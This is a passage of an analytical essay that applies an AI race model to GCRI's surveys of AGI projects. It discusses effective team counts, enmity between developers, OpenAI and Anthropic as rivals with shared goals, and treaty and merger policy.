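More teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams makes it more likely that the winner is capable enough to take full safety precautions and still win. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

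### Putting the survey's figures into the model

The published totals are of little use as values of n, the number of teams, because the modeled risk is nearly the same for each. If μ and enmity (e) are both 1 and nobody knows any team's capability, the risk is 97.8% with 45 teams and 98.6% with 72. For a race between 72 teams to be completely safe, enmity would have to be no more than 1/72.

A raw count also gives a GitHub hobbyist the same weight as DeepMind. A standard way to adjust for size in economics is to square the group's total size and divide by the sum of the members' squared sizes. Four equal firms then count as four, while one very large firm with many tiny rivals counts as little more than one. The table shows the results for the 72 projects, using the earlier middle estimates of their staff. The last column leaves out Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which were simulating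 brains and had little obvious reason to race DeepMind.

| Average staff of the largest projects | Effective number of projects | Without the two brain projects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 24 |
| 250 | 11 | 10 |
| 500 | 7 | 5 |

These figures are rough but more realistic than 72. The race would still be unsafe with so few teams, since seven equal teams with μ and e at 1 would face a risk of 86%.

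Staff numbers are also a poor measure of capability. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a small, underfunded group might get lucky. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the number of small projects hardly matters, because the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second-place team. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.2 gives 80%. The survey can't show who was ahead or by how much, because it puts DeepMind and OpenAI in the same size band. It also has no data on μ, the importance of skill relative to skimping on safety.

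Stated goals are the survey's closest thing to a measure of enmity. Fitzgerald and colleagues reason that projects may prefer their own AGI more strongly when they disagree about goals. But the survey codes what a project wants from AGI, while the model depends on how much the project would mind someone else getting there first. For example, the survey codes both a scientist who wants to understand the mind and one who wants the achievement of building AGI as intellectualist. The first could learn a lot from a rival's AGI, while the other would lose nearly everything if a rival built it first.

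### The argument that a race may be avoidable

Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that a risky race "may be avoidable". The part of their argument that concerns goals can be set out in steps:

1. Most projects state humanitarian or intellectualist goals.
2. Most of these projects mean what they say.
3. Projects that share a goal mind less if another project achieves it.
4. Projects that mind less about losing take fewer risks to win.
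5. A dangerous race may therefore be avoidable.

The survey supports the claim about stated goals, since 50 of the 54 projects that stated a goal had at least one of these two goals. It is much less certain that they were sincere. The race model supports the claim about risk-taking, because lower enmity never increases the danger in the model and usually reduces it. But neither the survey nor the model, which takes enmity as given, shows that projects with the same goal are content to let each other win.

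The authors also cite evidence of cooperation other than the projects' stated goals. Animats collaborated with NNAISENSE, the leader of Sigma had earlier helped to lead Soar, and the teams behind ACT-R and Leabra once combined their systems. DeepMind and OpenAI, which probably had the strongest reasons to race, worked together on safety. Most of the larger projects were in the United States and friendly countries, where informal coordination should be easier.

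The evidence of cooperation is strongest for academic projects. Of the 72 projects, 33 published at least some of their AGI code, five provided it on request and 34 did neither. Eleven of the 15 academic projects published code, compared with 14 of the 39 in private companies. The projects that GCRI first identified in 2020, mostly companies, had fewer connections to other projects. They were also less likely to publish their code, which Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest could indicate a more competitive field. Open code helps projects work together, but it also brings their capabilities closer, which can make a race more dangerous.

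The survey's evidence of cooperation between the United States and China is weaker. China was the lead or partner country in nine projects, and the United States was involved in six of them. Fitzgerald and colleagues say this suggests a relationship that is "more cooperative than competitive". But at least three of the six (AIBrain, Baidu Research and Tencent's AI laboratory) were companies with offices in both countries, and a company may open a foreign office to compete for staff. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues had already noted growing competition between the two countries for AI talent.

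### Rivals with the same mission

A group can sincerely want AGI to benefit everyone and also believe that no other group can be trusted to build it. If two groups both believe this, their shared goal gives them a reason to race.

OpenAI's founding fits this pattern. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit. Google already owned DeepMind, and the 2020 survey classifies the goals of both DeepMind and OpenAI as humanitarian. OpenAI launched in December 2015, and a decade later its lawyers were still citing the need to compete with Google DeepMind.

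OpenAI's 2018 charter is some evidence for the more hopeful view. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it, as a developer with low enmity toward its rivals would. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the other project's values were compatible, so the promise offers little protection against mutual distrust.

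Anthropic is a useful test because it did not exist when GCRI made its survey. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI a few months after GCRI had collected most of its data, and they founded Anthropic in 2021 with a stronger emphasis on safety. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. So a project with humanitarian goals produced a competitor with much the same goals. The founders' ties to OpenAI did not prevent this, and their experience there probably helped Anthropic catch up.

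Competition between well-meaning companies does not have to make them neglect safety, since a careful company might push others to do better. But Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause so that it now depends partly on what its competitors do, which is an example of the pressure the race model describes.

The model doesn't include distrust of other teams' precautions, but an example shows how such distrust could cause a race without any hostility. Suppose two teams are equally likely to win and each is 80% safe, but each believes the other is only 50% safe. Both then expect a good outcome 65% of the time. If one team could raise its chance of winning to 80% by lowering its safety to 70%, it would expect a good outcome 66% of the time, so the cut seems responsible. But if both teams make the same cut, neither gains an advantage, and the real risk of disaster rises from 20% to 30%.

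### What the surveys meant for policy

Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest different policies for different institutions. They still see a role for university review boards, but by 2020 such boards would have covered at most 15 of the 72 projects, and those 15 did not include DeepMind or OpenAI. For companies, they suggest financial incentives, government regulation and pressure from employees. They warn that companies may resist strict rules if research towards AGI also brings short-term profits. They think policymakers could concentrate on the largest projects, since the projects differ so much in size. That would fit the race model if the largest projects are also the most capable.

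Published code makes any of these policies harder to enforce, because people could continue the work in a country with no rules. Even so, the authors are optimistic about international policy, because most projects were in the United States and its allies, and they say a policy there could cover all of the larger ones. They use "allies" loosely, since two of the four largest projects were in neutral Switzerland. Their claim is also out of date, because three Chinese companies now appear on lists of leading developers.

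The race model suggests that a treaty could reduce risk even without China, and even if it made a less careful competitor more likely to win. With two teams and μ and e both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If a treaty forces one team to be completely safe and the other knows this, the unregulated team can compete while taking less risk, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. It wins two thirds of the time, but the risk of disaster falls to about 12%. The regulated team also benefits, because its chance of winning safely rises from 25% to 33%.

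This result depends on the unregulated team believing that its rival will keep to the treaty. It also assumes that each team cares only about its own success. The model doesn't cover a government that fears a rival's victory more than a disaster, because Armstrong and colleagues limit enmity to 1 or less.

Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging all the Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The race model can't settle this disagreement because it counts any safe AI as a success for its builder, even if the builder then uses it to dominate everyone else.

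### How later writers used the counts

Everitt and colleagues cite Baum's 2017 survey as a list of AGI projects and their attitudes to safety. They also use it as evidence that AGI is a distinct field with its own risks and ethical problems, even though governments had hardly any policies specifically for AGI. Marcus Hutter, one of Everitt's two coauthors, leads the AIXI project, which is on Baum's list.

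*Artificial Prometheans* (Menchaca 2020), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Mississippi, used Baum's 45 projects to compare the United States with China. It concludes that the government ran most of China's AGI projects, while most American ones were in universities and companies. GCRI's later data offer limited support for the claim about China. Of the five China-led projects in 2020, two belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two to Baidu and Tencent, and one to a developer on GitHub. With so few projects, a single mistake can change the comparison, and the thesis wrongly places the Swiss project Blue Brain in China.

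Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a network that studies the future, cites the 2020 total in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations. Glenn mentions the 72 projects in 37 countries while arguing that governments and companies are already racing to build AGI. Glenn wants an international treaty and a system to enforce it, and warns that these could take ten to twenty years or more to create. The submission doesn't mention that 53 of the 72 projects had no more than about 15 full-time staff, or that, according to the survey, a race might be avoidable.

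Glenn's evidence for a race between governments comes mainly from China's 2017 AI plan and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Since narrow AI already existed, Glenn assumes that both referred to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that the same plan and a similar statement by Putin mainly concerned narrow AI. Their interpretation is more convincing because governments also compete over technologies that already exist. They also found no large government projects in their survey, which supports their interpretation, although secret projects would not have appeared there.

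Since then, the idea of a race between states has become much more common. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examine how competition over AGI, particularly between the United States and China, could affect international stability. A count of projects is a poor guide to this kind of race, because if a government merged all its country's developers into one programme, the number of teams would fall but enmity towards the rival country could rise.
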